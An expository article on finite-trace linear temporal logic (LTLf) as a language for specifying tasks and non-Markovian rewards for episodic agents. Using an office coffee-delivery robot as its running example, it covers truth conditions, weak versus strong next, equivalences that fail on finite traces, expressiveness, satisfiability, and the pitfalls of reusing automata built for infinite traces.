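# Finite-trace temporal logic (LTLf) as a task language for episodic agents

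## Tasks that depend on a whole episode

Linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, is a formal language for describing finite sequences of events. Each formula is true of some sequences and false of others. A formula can require, for example, that a delivery follow every request for coffee, or that a robot stay out of a restricted area until it has permission. Planning researchers use these formulas to constrain plans, and specialists in business processes use them to specify which orders of tasks are allowed. Reinforcement learning researchers have also used them to define rewards since the late 2010s.

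Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards. In its standard model, each reward depends only on what has just happened. This works well for a robot whose task is to reach a room, but less well for one that should bring coffee only to people who asked for it, because they may have asked long before the coffee arrives.

### Two histories, one final state

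The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Some versions, such as the one in Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Reward Machines*, also let the reward depend on the next state, but it still cannot depend on earlier states or actions.

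A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that comes two steps later counts for 0.81. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a starting state until it reaches a terminal state or something outside the task, such as a time limit, cuts it off. If every episode is sure to end within some fixed number of steps, γ can safely equal 1, but over an endless run the undiscounted sum could grow without limit.

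In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) wanted to reward an agent for delivering coffee only if a request had come first. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) added restricted areas that a robot may enter only after getting permission. Suppose an office robot that fetches coffee has a state that records its location, whether it is carrying a cup, and which events are happening now, such as a request coming in or a cup landing on the desk. The state doesn't record anything about the past.

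In the first history, a robot is standing at the coffee machine with a full cup when a request comes in, and it carries the cup to the desk and hands it over. In the second history, the robot does the same thing without a request. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for the first delivery and 0 for the second. But when the robot hands over the cup, its state, its action and the resulting state are the same in both histories. A reward function that depends only on these three things must therefore give both deliveries the same reward.

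Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the history and not only on the latest state and action. A policy that chooses actions from the current state alone must treat the two arrivals at the desk alike, so the robot cannot learn to hand over the cup only when someone has asked for it.

Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state contains. If the office had a lamp that lit up at each request and stayed lit until the coffee came, and the robot's state included the lamp, the same reward would be Markovian. The methods that follow automatically add this kind of information to the state.

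### Propositions, labels and traces

A formula about an episode needs something to be about, and raw states are usually too detailed. The usual move is to pick a few propositions, which are yes-or-no facts about one moment. For the office robot four are enough:

- r: someone is requesting coffee
- c: the robot is delivering coffee
- p: someone is granting the robot permission to enter the restricted area
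- z: the robot is in the restricted area

A labelling function maps what happens in the environment to a label, the set of propositions true at that moment. With four propositions there are 2⁴ = 16 possible labels, including the empty one. An episode produces a trace, which is the sequence of its labels, and each position in the trace is called an instant. Here is an episode of five instants.

| Instant | What happens | Label |
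|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone asks for coffee | {r} |
| 1 | A guard lets the robot into the restricted area | {p} |
| 2 | The robot crosses the restricted area | {z} |
| 3 | The robot puts the coffee on the desk | {c} |
| 4 | The robot stands idle | {} |

Its trace is ⟨{r}, {p}, {z}, {c}, {}⟩. Any proposition missing from a label is false at that instant. Several propositions can be true at the same instant. For example, if the guard had spoken while the robot was already inside, the label would have been {p, z}.

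Papers differ on where the labels attach. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, label states, and the table above follows them, so four moves between five states give five labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues label transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the resulting state. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, do the same and get one label per move. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also labels transitions, but adds an empty label at the front for the starting position. In its version of the coffee task, an agent on a grid must visit the coffee machine and then the office, and a successful history of four moves becomes a trace of five instants: nothing, coffee, nothing, nothing, office. The difference is mostly bookkeeping, but adding or dropping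 a label at the front can change the truth value of a formula about the first instant.

The choice of propositions matters more. A formula can depend only on the trace, which omits most of what happens, including the robot's route, the temperature of the coffee and where the cup landed. If the labelling function puts c in the label whenever the cup leaves the robot's gripper, then dropping the cup on the floor counts as a delivery in any formula.

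### Memory as an automaton

The standard remedy for a non-Markovian reward is to add memory to the state until the reward becomes Markovian. Sometimes this is easy. If an agent should earn a reward only the first time it achieves some goal, it is enough to add one bit that records whether the goal has already been true (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006, *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*).

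The coffee task also needs only one bit of memory, but how that bit is updated depends on which deliveries are rewarded. Bacchus and colleagues distinguish rewarding every delivery that comes after a request from rewarding only the first such delivery. If every delivery counts, the bit switches on at the first request and stays on, so after a single request at nine in the morning the robot is rewarded for every cup it hands out until evening. If only the first counts, each delivery switches the bit off until the next request. This difference in one transition would train robots to behave very differently.

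Other tasks need far more memory. Suppose the robot should earn a reward only for coffee delivered exactly ten steps after a request, and requests can arrive at any step. The memory must then record whether a request arrived at each of the last ten steps, which takes ten bits, or 1,024 possible contents. Thiébaux and colleagues use this pattern to show that the number of possible contents can be exponential in the size of the formula, even for the smallest adequate memory. Bacchus and colleagues had already warned that enlarging the state well by hand takes "considerable cleverness", particularly when the result has to stay small.

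The agent could instead learn its own memory, for instance with a recurrent neural network. Brindise and colleagues object that such networks get slower and less accurate as the memory grows, partly because they cannot reliably pick out which past events matter. It also seems wasteful to make the agent learn what to remember when the designer knows the task in advance.

A finite automaton is a precise description of a small memory. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) defines a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) in the usual way, with an alphabet (for the robot, the sixteen labels), a finite set of states, an initial state, a transition function that maps a state and a label to the next state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton starts in its initial state and makes one transition for each label in the trace. It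 accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state.

For the rule "a delivery answers every request", two states are enough. Call them q₀, "nothing owed", and q₁, "coffee owed". The automaton starts in q₀, which is also its only accepting state. From q₀ it moves to q₁ on any label that contains r but not c, and from q₁ it moves back on any label that contains c. On every other label it stays put. On the five-instant trace it runs as follows:

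q₀ –{r}→ q₁ –{p}→ q₁ –{z}→ q₁ –{c}→ q₀ –{}→ q₀

It finishes in q₀, so it accepts. Had the episode stopped at instant 2, it would have finished in q₁ and rejected.

The two histories described earlier have the traces ⟨{r}, {}, {c}⟩ and ⟨{}, {}, {c}⟩. Just before the handover, the environment is in the same state in both, but the automaton is in q₁ in the first and q₀ in the second. The pair of environment state and automaton state therefore distinguishes the histories. A reward defined on this pair can be Markovian, and an agent whose policy depends on the pair can hand over the cup in one history and keep it in the other.

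Both histories end in q₀, so the automaton accepts both. The second contains no request, so it cannot violate a rule about requests. A designer who rewards acceptance therefore also rewards the unrequested coffee. To reward only the requested delivery, the designer can attach the reward to the move from q₁ to q₀. A reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs rewards, makes this possible. Corazza and colleagues describe its role as keeping just enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into a Markovian one.

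Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine, because it has finitely many states, cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has reached a given state. For the same reason, if episodes can be arbitrarily long, a finite automaton cannot express the rule that the robot must make exactly as many deliveries as it has had requests. If episode length is capped, the counts are bounded and an automaton can express the rule, though it may need many states.

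### From programs that never halt to runs that stop

An automaton with two hundred states is hard to draw by hand, so designers would rather write a formula and let an algorithm construct the automaton. This idea is older than LTLf. Bacchus and colleagues wrote their rewards in PLTL, a logic of the past whose formulas are true or false of the history so far. A formula can express, for example, that coffee has just arrived and that a request came in earlier. Thiébaux and colleagues preferred a logic of the future because a planner could then construct the enlarged states as its search reached them. In their logic, $FLTL, the symbol "$" means that the agent receives its reward now. Brafman and colleagues later judged the semantics of $FLTL more complicated than necessary and observed that many of its formulas do not describe a reasonable reward.

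Linear temporal logic (LTL) comes from the study of computer programs. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that existing work on correctness dealt with programs that begin, compute something and finish, and ignored operating systems, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation". An operating system has no final output to check, but one can require that it eventually grant every request for a computing resource. The coffee rule has the same form, except that Pnueli's program runs forever. LTL formulas are therefore true or false of infinite traces.

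Planning researchers adopted linear temporal logic (LTL) to state goals about the course of a plan as well as its end point, and they applied it to finite plans. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) describes LTL as the basis for the trajectory constraints of PDDL 3.0, a version of the standard language for planning problems, and for DECLARE, a system that describes a business process by constraints on the order of tasks instead of by a flowchart. Business processes such as insurance claims also end, so the traces that record them are finite.

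Using LTL's notation for finite traces was harmless, but using its algorithms, which were designed for infinite traces, caused errors. Pešić, Bošnački and van der Aalst (2010), in *Enacting Declarative Languages using LTL*, give an example with two rules: every completed task A needs a later B, and every completed B needs a later A. They built an automaton for these rules by a standard method for infinite traces. After a run in which A had happened but B had not, the automaton was in an accepting state, so the software would have wrongly reported that the process satisfied its rules. An automaton for infinite traces accepts a trace if it visits accepting states infinitely often, so being in one when a run stops doesn't show that the run satisfies the rules.

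In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) defined the finite reading as a logic of its own, which they called LTLf. They cited several earlier papers that had used this reading, but in their view AI researchers had hardly discussed what changes when the trace ends. They kept Pnueli's syntax, gave truth conditions that refer explicitly to a last instant, and worked out what the logic can and cannot express. LTLf is weaker than its users might have supposed; for example, no LTLf formula is true of exactly the traces of even length. The same paper proposed a more expressive logic, LDLf, which can express such properties.

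Brafman and colleagues then applied this logic to the problem that Bacchus and colleagues had posed two decades earlier. The designer writes a formula and assigns it a numerical reward. An algorithm compiles the formula into a DFA, which runs alongside the environment and makes one transition per step. The reward is Markovian over the combined state of the environment and the DFA, so ordinary MDP methods apply again. Brafman and colleagues show that an optimal policy for the combined process is also optimal for the original problem, in which the reward depends on history.

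The proof covers planning, where the transition probabilities are known, but not reinforcement learning, which was left to future work. In reinforcement learning, the formula becomes an automaton, the automaton defines a reward, and the agent learns its behaviour from that reward. The first two steps are mathematical and can be exactly right. But the formula may not capture what the designer wanted, and an agent with a limited number of episodes may never find the policy that maximises the reward.

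## The syntax and truth conditions of LTLf

A designer who writes G(r → F c) needs to know exactly which episodes make it true. LTLf has a small grammar, with one truth condition for each kind of formula, so the designer can work this out by hand. Most of the difficulty comes at the last instant of the trace, where some familiar laws of temporal logic no longer hold.

### The grammar

The formulas of LTLf are the propositions and all expressions built from them by forming "not φ", "φ and ψ", X φ ("next φ") and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"), where φ and ψ are formulas.

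Suppose the instants of a trace run from 0 to n. De Giacomo and Vardi define truth at an instant i as follows:

- A proposition a is true at i if it belongs to the label at i.
- "not φ" is true at i if φ is not true at i.
- "φ and ψ" is true at i if both φ and ψ are true at i.
- X φ is true at i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some instant j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every instant k with i ≤ k < j.

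A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at instant 0.

The end of the trace appears twice in these conditions, as i < n and as j ≤ n. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) points to both. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which uses LTLf for reinforcement learning episodes of fixed length, describes i < n as the only place where finiteness matters. That seems too narrow, because the bound on j makes G F c mean only that c is true at the last instant.

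As is usual in LTLf papers, φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at i, whatever φ is. Wilke (1999), in *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties*, uses a stricter "until" that requires ψ to be true at i + 1 or later. With that version, X φ needs no separate rule because it is the same as "false U φ". Since "false" is never true, there can be no instants between i and the one where φ is true, so φ must be true at i + 1.

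The other operators are abbreviations. "Or", "true" and implication (→) have their usual definitions, so φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false.

| Formula | Abbreviates | True at instant i when |
|---|---|---|
| F φ | true U φ | φ is true at i or at some later instant |
| G φ | not F not φ | φ is true at every instant from i to n |
| φ W ψ | (φ U ψ) or G φ | φ stays true until ψ is true, or to the end of the trace |
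| φ R ψ | not ((not φ) U (not ψ)) | ψ stays true up to and including the first instant at which φ is true, or to the end of the trace |
| WX φ | not X not φ | i = n, or φ is true at i + 1 |
| last | not X true | i = n |

Two formulas specify much of the office robot's job. G(r → F c) requires a delivery for every request, and (not z) W p requires the robot to stay out of the restricted area until it has permission. De Giacomo and colleagues list both among DECLARE's standard patterns, as "response" and "precedence".

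Small changes to these formulas change which episodes satisfy them. Because F includes the present, a single label {r, c} satisfies G(r → F c). Requiring the coffee to come strictly later takes G(r → X F c). Replacing W with U in the second formula would make it false of every episode in which nobody grants permission, even if the robot stays out. The formula p R (not z) is stricter than (not z) W p in another way. If the robot steps into the area at the instant of the first permission, giving the label {p, z}, the episode satisfies (not z) W p but not p R (not z).

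### Strong and weak next

Before the last instant, X φ and WX φ have the same truth value. At the last instant, X φ is false for every φ, including "true", and WX φ is true for every φ, including "false". So no trace satisfies X false, but every trace with a single instant satisfies WX false.

The choice between X and WX determines whether an obligation still unmet when the episode ends counts as a violation. Suppose the robot must deliver coffee one instant after each request, and a request arrives at the last instant. Then G(r → X c) is false, but G(r → WX c) can still be true. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking*, point out that no finite trace satisfies G X a, because X a fails at the last instant. A robot rewarded for satisfying G X (not z) could therefore never earn the reward, even if it always avoided the restricted area.

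Negation turns each operator into the other, so "not X a" is equivalent to "WX not a". Before the last instant, both are true if a is false at the next instant. At the last instant, "not X a" is true because X a is false, and "WX not a" is true because every WX formula is true there. "X not a" is false at the last instant, so it isn't equivalent to either.

Papers use conflicting notation for weak and strong next. Pucella (2005), in *The Finite and the Infinite in Temporal Logic*, writes weak next as an empty circle, while Campbell and Greenberg (2021), in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*, use the same circle for strong next. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* writes weak next as a plain X and adds an exclamation mark for strong next. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks the behaviour of language-model agents that use tools, notes that some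 people write strong next as X with a subscript w, which is how Li and colleagues write weak next. A formula copied from one paper into another paper's software may therefore change meaning at the last instant.

### Laws of LTL that fail

Several standard equivalences that hold on infinite traces fail on finite ones, always at the last instant. According to Campbell and Greenberg, the prevailing view for nearly thirty years after Pnueli's paper was that proofs about infinite traces also held for finite ones.

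| Equivalence in ordinary LTL | At the last instant of a finite trace | Version that holds in LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| not X φ ≡ X not φ | Left side true, right side false | not X φ ≡ WX not φ |
| X(φ → ψ) ≡ (X φ → X ψ) | Left side false, right side true | WX(φ → ψ) ≡ (WX φ → WX ψ) |
| G φ ≡ φ and X G φ | If φ is true: left side true, right side false | G φ ≡ φ and WX G φ |
| φ W ψ ≡ ψ or (φ and X(φ W ψ)) | If φ is true and ψ is false: left side true, right side false | φ W ψ ≡ ψ or (φ and WX(φ W ψ)) |

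One LTL rule of inference also fails in LTLf. In LTL, if φ is true at every instant of every trace, then so is X φ. In LTLf, the formula "true" is a counterexample, because X true is false at the last instant of a trace. The rule works only with WX in place of X.

The laws F φ ≡ φ or X F φ and φ U ψ ≡ ψ or (φ and X(φ U ψ)) still hold, but they need the strong operator X, so replacing every X with WX would be a mistake. If F c were equivalent to "c or WX F c", then F c would be true at the last instant of every episode, and stopping would count as a delivery. Pucella gives a similar counterexample for U on a trace with one instant. F and U need X because they require something to happen, whereas G, W and R need WX because they require that nothing go wrong.

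Pucella also shows that complete axiom systems for finite and infinite traces can differ in only one axiom. A shared list of axioms proves everything that holds on all traces, finite and infinite. Adding "F last", which is true when the trace has a final instant, gives a complete system for finite traces, and adding "not last" instead gives one for infinite traces.

### Evaluating a formula from the end

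The laws with X and WX define the truth value at each instant in terms of the next, so evaluation can start at the last instant, where the label alone determines the truth value of every formula. Li and colleagues give the rules for a trace of one instant: X φ is false, WX φ is true, and φ U ψ and φ R ψ have the truth value of ψ. By the same reasoning, F φ and G φ have the value of φ, and φ W ψ has the value of "φ or ψ".

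Here are both of the robot's rules on the trace ⟨{r}, {p}, {z}, {c}, {}⟩, with the last instant at the top.

| Instant | Label | F c | r → F c | G(r → F c) | not z | (not z) W p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {} | false | true | true | true | true |
| 3 | {c} | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | {z} | true | true | true | false | **false** |
| 1 | {p} | true | true | true | true | true |
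| 0 | {r} | true | true | **true** | true | **true** |

An entry for F c is true if c is in its row's label or F c is true in the row above. An entry for G(r → F c) is true if r → F c is true in its own row and G(r → F c) is true in the row above. A true entry for (not z) W p requires either that p is in its row's label, or that z is absent from that label and the entry above is true.

The trace satisfies both formulas, since both are true at instant 0. The second is false at instant 2, where the robot is in the restricted area and the permission was given earlier. This matters only if the designer puts the formula inside another operator. For example, G((not z) W p) is false of this trace because it applies the rule from every instant, and a permission given before that instant doesn't count. It is a stricter rule, although it looks like a more emphatic version of the same one.

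If the episode had stopped at instant 2, F c would have been false at all three instants. Since r is true at instant 0, G(r → F c) would have been false at instant 0, which agrees with the two-state automaton for the same rule.

### Empty traces

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at instant 0. An empty trace has no instant 0, so definitions usually exclude empty traces. Campbell and Greenberg also consider truth at every instant of a trace, and they add that every formula would trivially hold in an empty one.

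*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) does allow the empty trace, because this makes it easier to combine monitors, which are programs that check a running process against rules. It extends the truth conditions past the end of the trace, where every proposition is false. X φ, F φ and φ U ψ are also false there, because they need an instant that doesn't exist. WX φ, G φ and φ R ψ are true, because no instants remain at which they could fail, so G φ no longer implies F φ.

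Negation becomes ambiguous once empty traces are allowed. "Not z" could mean that there is a current label and it lacks z, which is false of the empty trace, or that no current label contains z, which is true of it. On the first reading, the empty trace satisfies G(not z) without satisfying "not z". The definition of "last" must also change, because "not X true" is now true both at the final instant and after it. The monitoring paper therefore introduces "end", which is true once no instants remain, and defines "last" as the instant just before "end" becomes true.

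Most recent papers consider only non-empty traces. *Time to Reason* (2026), *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) and *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) state this restriction explicitly, while *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* also allows the empty trace. The choice has little effect on what the logic can express, since a theorem in *A Survey on the Local Divisor Technique* (2014) implies that adding or removing the empty trace never makes the remaining traces harder to describe.

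The empty trace can matter in software. When labels belong to transitions, the trace is empty until the first move, so a program that checks G(not z) at the start has to return some answer.

### What LTLf can express

LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic over finite orders. First-order formulas can quantify over instants ("every instant" or "some instant"), compare the order of two instants, and express whether a proposition is true at an instant. For example, G(r → F c) becomes "for every instant x at which r is true, there is an instant y, at or after x, at which c is true". De Giacomo and Vardi translate every LTLf operator this way, which is easy because the truth conditions already have this form.

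The converse, that LTLf can express everything first-order logic can, is much harder to prove. Wilke credits a 1968 result by Kamp, who needed both past and future operators, and a 1980 improvement by Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi, who needed only future operators.

Star-free regular expressions also have the same power, as Cohen, Perrin and Pin explain in *On the expressive power of temporal logic*. A regular expression describes a set of sequences, and ordinary ones use a star to mean "repeat any number of times". Star-free expressions have no star but allow complement, which gives all the sequences outside a given set and can replace many uses of the star. For example, "the robot never enters the restricted area" can be written with a star as a repeated label without z. It can be written without a star as the complement of "anything, then a label with z, then anything", where "anything"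 is the complement of the empty set.

LTLf can express any particular trace length. For example, X X X last is true of exactly the traces with four instants. But LTLf can't express that the length is even, although a DFA needs only two states for this, "even so far" and "odd so far". Wilke's general test is that LTLf can express a regular set of traces if and only if the smallest DFA for it has no counter, which is a cycle of at least two different states that the DFA goes round by reading the same string repeatedly. The two states of the even-length DFA form a counter because every label switches the DFA from one to the other.

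*Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) proved a similar limit for infinite sequences, and the same reasoning works for finite ones. Traces whose labels are all empty differ only in length. Each X moves evaluation one instant forward, so a formula with k occurrences of X can detect the end only from within k steps of it. U can reach any distance ahead, but it requires only that one formula hold eventually and another hold until then. When all the labels are identical, its truth value is the same at every instant far from the end. A formula with k occurrences of X therefore can't distinguish length k + 1 from length k + 2, so it can't express that a trace has even length.

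For the same reason, LTLf can't require the robot to report its position at every tenth instant while leaving it free to report or not at the other instants. If episodes have a maximum length, the designer can work around this by listing the cases one by one. The designer can also add a proposition, say "tick", that is true at instant 0 and then alternates between false and true. The labelling function then tracks parity, so F(last and not tick) is true of exactly the even-length traces.

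LTLf also cannot express what might have happened, because a formula is true or false of a single episode. As De Giacomo and Vardi note, a formula can express that an action's precondition held whenever the action occurred, but not that the action was possible whenever the precondition held. Similarly, LTLf cannot express "The robot could always have left the restricted area", which is a claim about alternative episodes.

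### Checking a specification for contradictions

A formula is satisfiable if at least one finite trace makes it true. Suppose a designer writes these rules for the robot:

- F c: it delivers coffee at some point.
- G(c → z): it delivers only inside the restricted area.
- (not z) W p: it stays out of that area until it has permission.
- G(not p): nobody ever grants permission.

Each rule is reasonable in some office, and any three of them can be satisfied together, but no trace satisfies all four. An agent rewarded only for satisfying all four would never receive a reward, and its designer might spend days looking for a fault in the learning algorithm.

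A satisfiability checker would find the conflict before training. For ordinary LTL, *LTLGuard* (2026) describes the typical output as an example trace or an unsatisfiable core, a smaller set of rules that already contradict one another. The same check can be used to test whether one rule implies another or is true of every trace. A rule implies another if it cannot be satisfied together with the other's negation, and it is true of every trace if its own negation is unsatisfiable.

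De Giacomo and Vardi show that LTLf satisfiability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time, and a complete problem is as hard as any in the class. A designer can therefore always determine in principle whether a formula is satisfiable, but every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

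One way to show that LTLf satisfiability is in PSPACE is to translate LTLf formulas into ordinary LTL, whose satisfiability problem was already known to be in PSPACE. The translation extends a finite trace forever with instants marked "end". De Giacomo and colleagues' 2014 version rewrites X φ as X(φ and not end) and φ U ψ as φ U (ψ and not end), so that nothing after the end can help satisfy the formula. It also requires "end" to become true eventually and then stay true.

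Li and colleagues search directly for a finite trace instead of translating the formula into ordinary LTL. They build the trace one instant at a time and record what the rest of it must still satisfy. There may be exponentially many such records, but each is small. The search can stop at the first acceptable ending, whereas a checker for infinite traces must find a suitable cycle that can repeat forever. Their prototype significantly outperformed the tools that went through ordinary LTL.

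To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, De Giacomo and Vardi encode STRIPS planning, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is a classic format for planning problems in which each action has a precondition, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. The encoding uses one proposition for each fact and one for each action, and an action's proposition is true at an instant if the action has just happened. For an action "deliver" the formulas would look like this:

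- G(X deliver → (holding cup and at desk)) states the precondition.
- G(X deliver → X(served and not holding cup)) states the effects.
- G(X deliver → (at desk ↔ X at desk)) says that the robot's position doesn't change, and every other unaffected fact gets a similar formula.

Further formulas describe the starting state, allow exactly one action at each instant and require the goal, here F served. The strong next is safe to use on the left of the arrow. X deliver is false at the last instant, so none of these rules requires another instant.

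The conjunction of all these formulas is satisfiable if and only if a plan exists, and any trace that satisfies it is a run of such a plan. Since the conjunction is only polynomially larger than the planning problem, a fast method for deciding whether any LTLf formula is satisfiable would also quickly decide whether any STRIPS problem has a plan. Some STRIPS problems have only exponentially long plans, so the shortest trace that satisfies a formula can be exponentially longer than the formula.

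Satisfiability is easier to check when episodes have a time limit. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that when the trace length is bounded, the problem is only NP-complete. The bounded check is also more useful for an agent with time-limited episodes, because a formula that needs 300 instants can't be satisfied in an episode of 100.

Whether a formula is satisfiable does not depend on the environment. F c is satisfiable even if the office has no coffee machine, unless the designer adds formulas that describe the office, as the STRIPS encoding does. If the environment can respond to an action in several ways, one satisfying trace is not enough, because the agent needs a strategy that works whatever the response. Finding such a strategy is the LTLf synthesis problem, which Cao and colleagues describe as 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time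 grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

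## How the same formula changes meaning between finite and infinite traces

LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, so a designer can copy a formula from a program verification textbook and use it for episodes. Some formulas keep their meaning, but others mean something quite different on finite traces.

### "Always eventually" and "eventually always"

Let c mean that the robot delivers coffee. On an infinite trace, G F c is true if the robot delivers coffee infinitely often, so that at every instant another delivery is still to come. F G c is true if, from some instant on, c is always true. A trace on which c alternates between true and false forever satisfies G F c but not F G c.

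On a finite trace, both formulas are true exactly when c is true at the last instant. Call that instant n.

- Suppose c is true at n. Every instant of the trace is at or before n, so F c is true at all of them, and G F c is true. G c is true at n, so F G c is true as well.
- Suppose G F c is true. Then F c is true at n. The only instant at or after n is n itself, so c is true there.
- Suppose F G c is true. Then c is true at every instant from some i up to n, and therefore at n.

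The proof works for any formula in place of c. On infinite traces, every string of F's and G's in front of c reduces to F c, G c, G F c or F G c, which all have different meanings. On finite traces, G F c and F G c mean the same thing, so there are only three distinct meanings.

De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F c is therefore no longer a fairness condition. A designer who writes G F c to make the robot keep delivering coffee would reward an episode with a single delivery at the last instant, but not one with fifty deliveries and an idle final step.

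The finite meaning is occasionally useful. In *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) give the example of a conference where every reviewer must reach a moment after which all their submissions eventually receive an evaluation. On finite traces, this sets a deadline, because the evaluations must be in by the last instant.

G(r → F c) does not collapse in this way, because the implication separates G from F, but the way a trace can violate it does change. On infinite traces, no finite prefix proves a violation, since the coffee might still come, whereas a finite episode that ends with an unanswered request is a complete counterexample. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) draws the same contrast for process rules, describing a formula that has only infinite counterexamples in LTL but finite ones in LTLf.

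### A task that can never finish

De Giacomo and colleagues give a formula that an infinite trace can satisfy and no finite trace can. With the robot's propositions it is:

F r and G(r → F c) and G(c → F r) and G(not r or not c)

In words, a request comes at some point, a delivery follows every request, another request follows every delivery, and no request coincides with a delivery. The infinite trace ⟨{r}, {c}, {r}, {c}, …⟩ satisfies all four conditions.

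A finite trace that satisfies F r has a last instant at which r or c is true. If r is true there, G(r → F c) requires a delivery at that instant or later. No delivery comes later, so r and c would have to be true together, which the formula forbids. If c is true there, G(c → F r) leads to the same contradiction. So no finite trace satisfies the formula.

Even simple constraint languages allow such requirements. Bauer and Haslum found one in PDDL 3.0 (*LTL Goal Specifications Revisited*, 2010). Applied to the robot, it requires that whenever the robot is inside the restricted area, it is outside at some later instant, and whenever it is outside, it is inside at some later instant. At the last instant of a finite trace, the robot is either inside or outside and no instant follows, so it violates one half of the requirement.

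The formula about requests and deliveries also shows what goes wrong when programmers reuse automata. Here is a Büchi automaton for it, the usual kind for infinite traces. It starts in s₀ and must visit s₂, its only accepting state, infinitely often to accept a trace.

| State | Label has r only | Label has c only | Label has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀: waiting for a request | s₁ | s₀ | s₀ |
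| s₁: waiting for a delivery | s₁ | s₂ | s₁ |
| s₂: delivery just made | s₁ | s₀ | s₀ |

The automaton rejects any trace with a label that contains both r and c, because no state has a transition for such a label. It accepts ⟨{r}, {c}, {r}, {c}, …⟩, on which it alternates between s₁ and s₂ forever.

If a programmer runs this automaton on finite traces and counts a run as accepting whenever it ends in s₂, the automaton accepts ⟨{r}, {c}⟩, although no request follows the delivery. A correct finite automaton for the formula accepts no trace.

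The wrong answers depend on which Büchi automaton the programmer starts from. On infinite traces, the formula is true exactly when r and c are each true infinitely often and never at the same time. Swapping r and c throughout the automaton therefore gives another correct Büchi automaton for the same formula. When this swapped version is relabelled as a finite automaton, it rejects ⟨{r}, {c}⟩ and accepts ⟨{c}, {r}⟩.

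According to De Giacomo and colleagues, Edelkamp proposed this relabelling for planning in 2006, and Gerevini and colleagues adopted it in 2009. The error that Pešić and colleagues found in process software has the same source. The error may have lasted because relabelling often works. For example, the two-state automaton for G(r → F c) is correct both as a Büchi automaton and as a DFA.

### Marking the end of the trace

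A safer way to reuse LTL tools is the translation used to prove that LTLf satisfiability is in PSPACE. It extends each finite trace forever with instants where a new proposition, end, is true and every other proposition is false. For example, ⟨{r}, {c}⟩ becomes ⟨{r}, {c}, {end}, {end}, …⟩.

The formula has to change too. Write f(φ) for the translation of φ. Propositions stay as they are, f(not φ) is "not f(φ)", and f(φ and ψ) is "f(φ) and f(ψ)". The temporal operators change as follows:

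| LTLf formula | LTL translation |
|---|---|
| X φ | X(f(φ) and not end) |
| WX φ | X(f(φ) or end) |
| φ U ψ | f(φ) U (f(ψ) and not end) |
| F φ | F(f(φ) and not end) |
| G φ | G(f(φ) or end) |

G and WX require nothing after the end of the trace. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a finite trace satisfies φ if and only if its extension satisfies f(φ).

In 2006, van der Aalst and Pešić added an end marker to traces but did not translate the formulas. De Giacomo and colleagues call this approach appealing but incorrect in general, and they worked out when it is correct. They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if every finite trace satisfies it exactly when the extended trace satisfies the same untranslated formula in LTL.

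F c is insensitive because c is false after the end, so the extension can't add a delivery. G(not z) is insensitive because z is also false after the end. G c is sensitive because LTL requires c to hold forever, while LTLf requires it only until the trace ends. For example, ⟨{c}, {c}⟩ satisfies G c, but its extension violates it. F(not c) is also sensitive, since ⟨{c}⟩ violates it and the extension satisfies it.

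Combining insensitive formulas with "not" and "and" always gives another insensitive formula. Artale and colleagues note that adding F or G may not, since F(not c) is sensitive even though "not c" is insensitive. Both of the robot's main rules, G(r → F c) and (not z) W p, are insensitive because there are no new requests, late deliveries or further visits to the restricted area after the end.

For less obvious cases there is an exact test. A formula φ is insensitive if and only if the following LTL formula is valid, meaning true of every infinite trace:

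(not end and F end and G(end → X end) and G(end → all other propositions are false)) → (φ ↔ f(φ))

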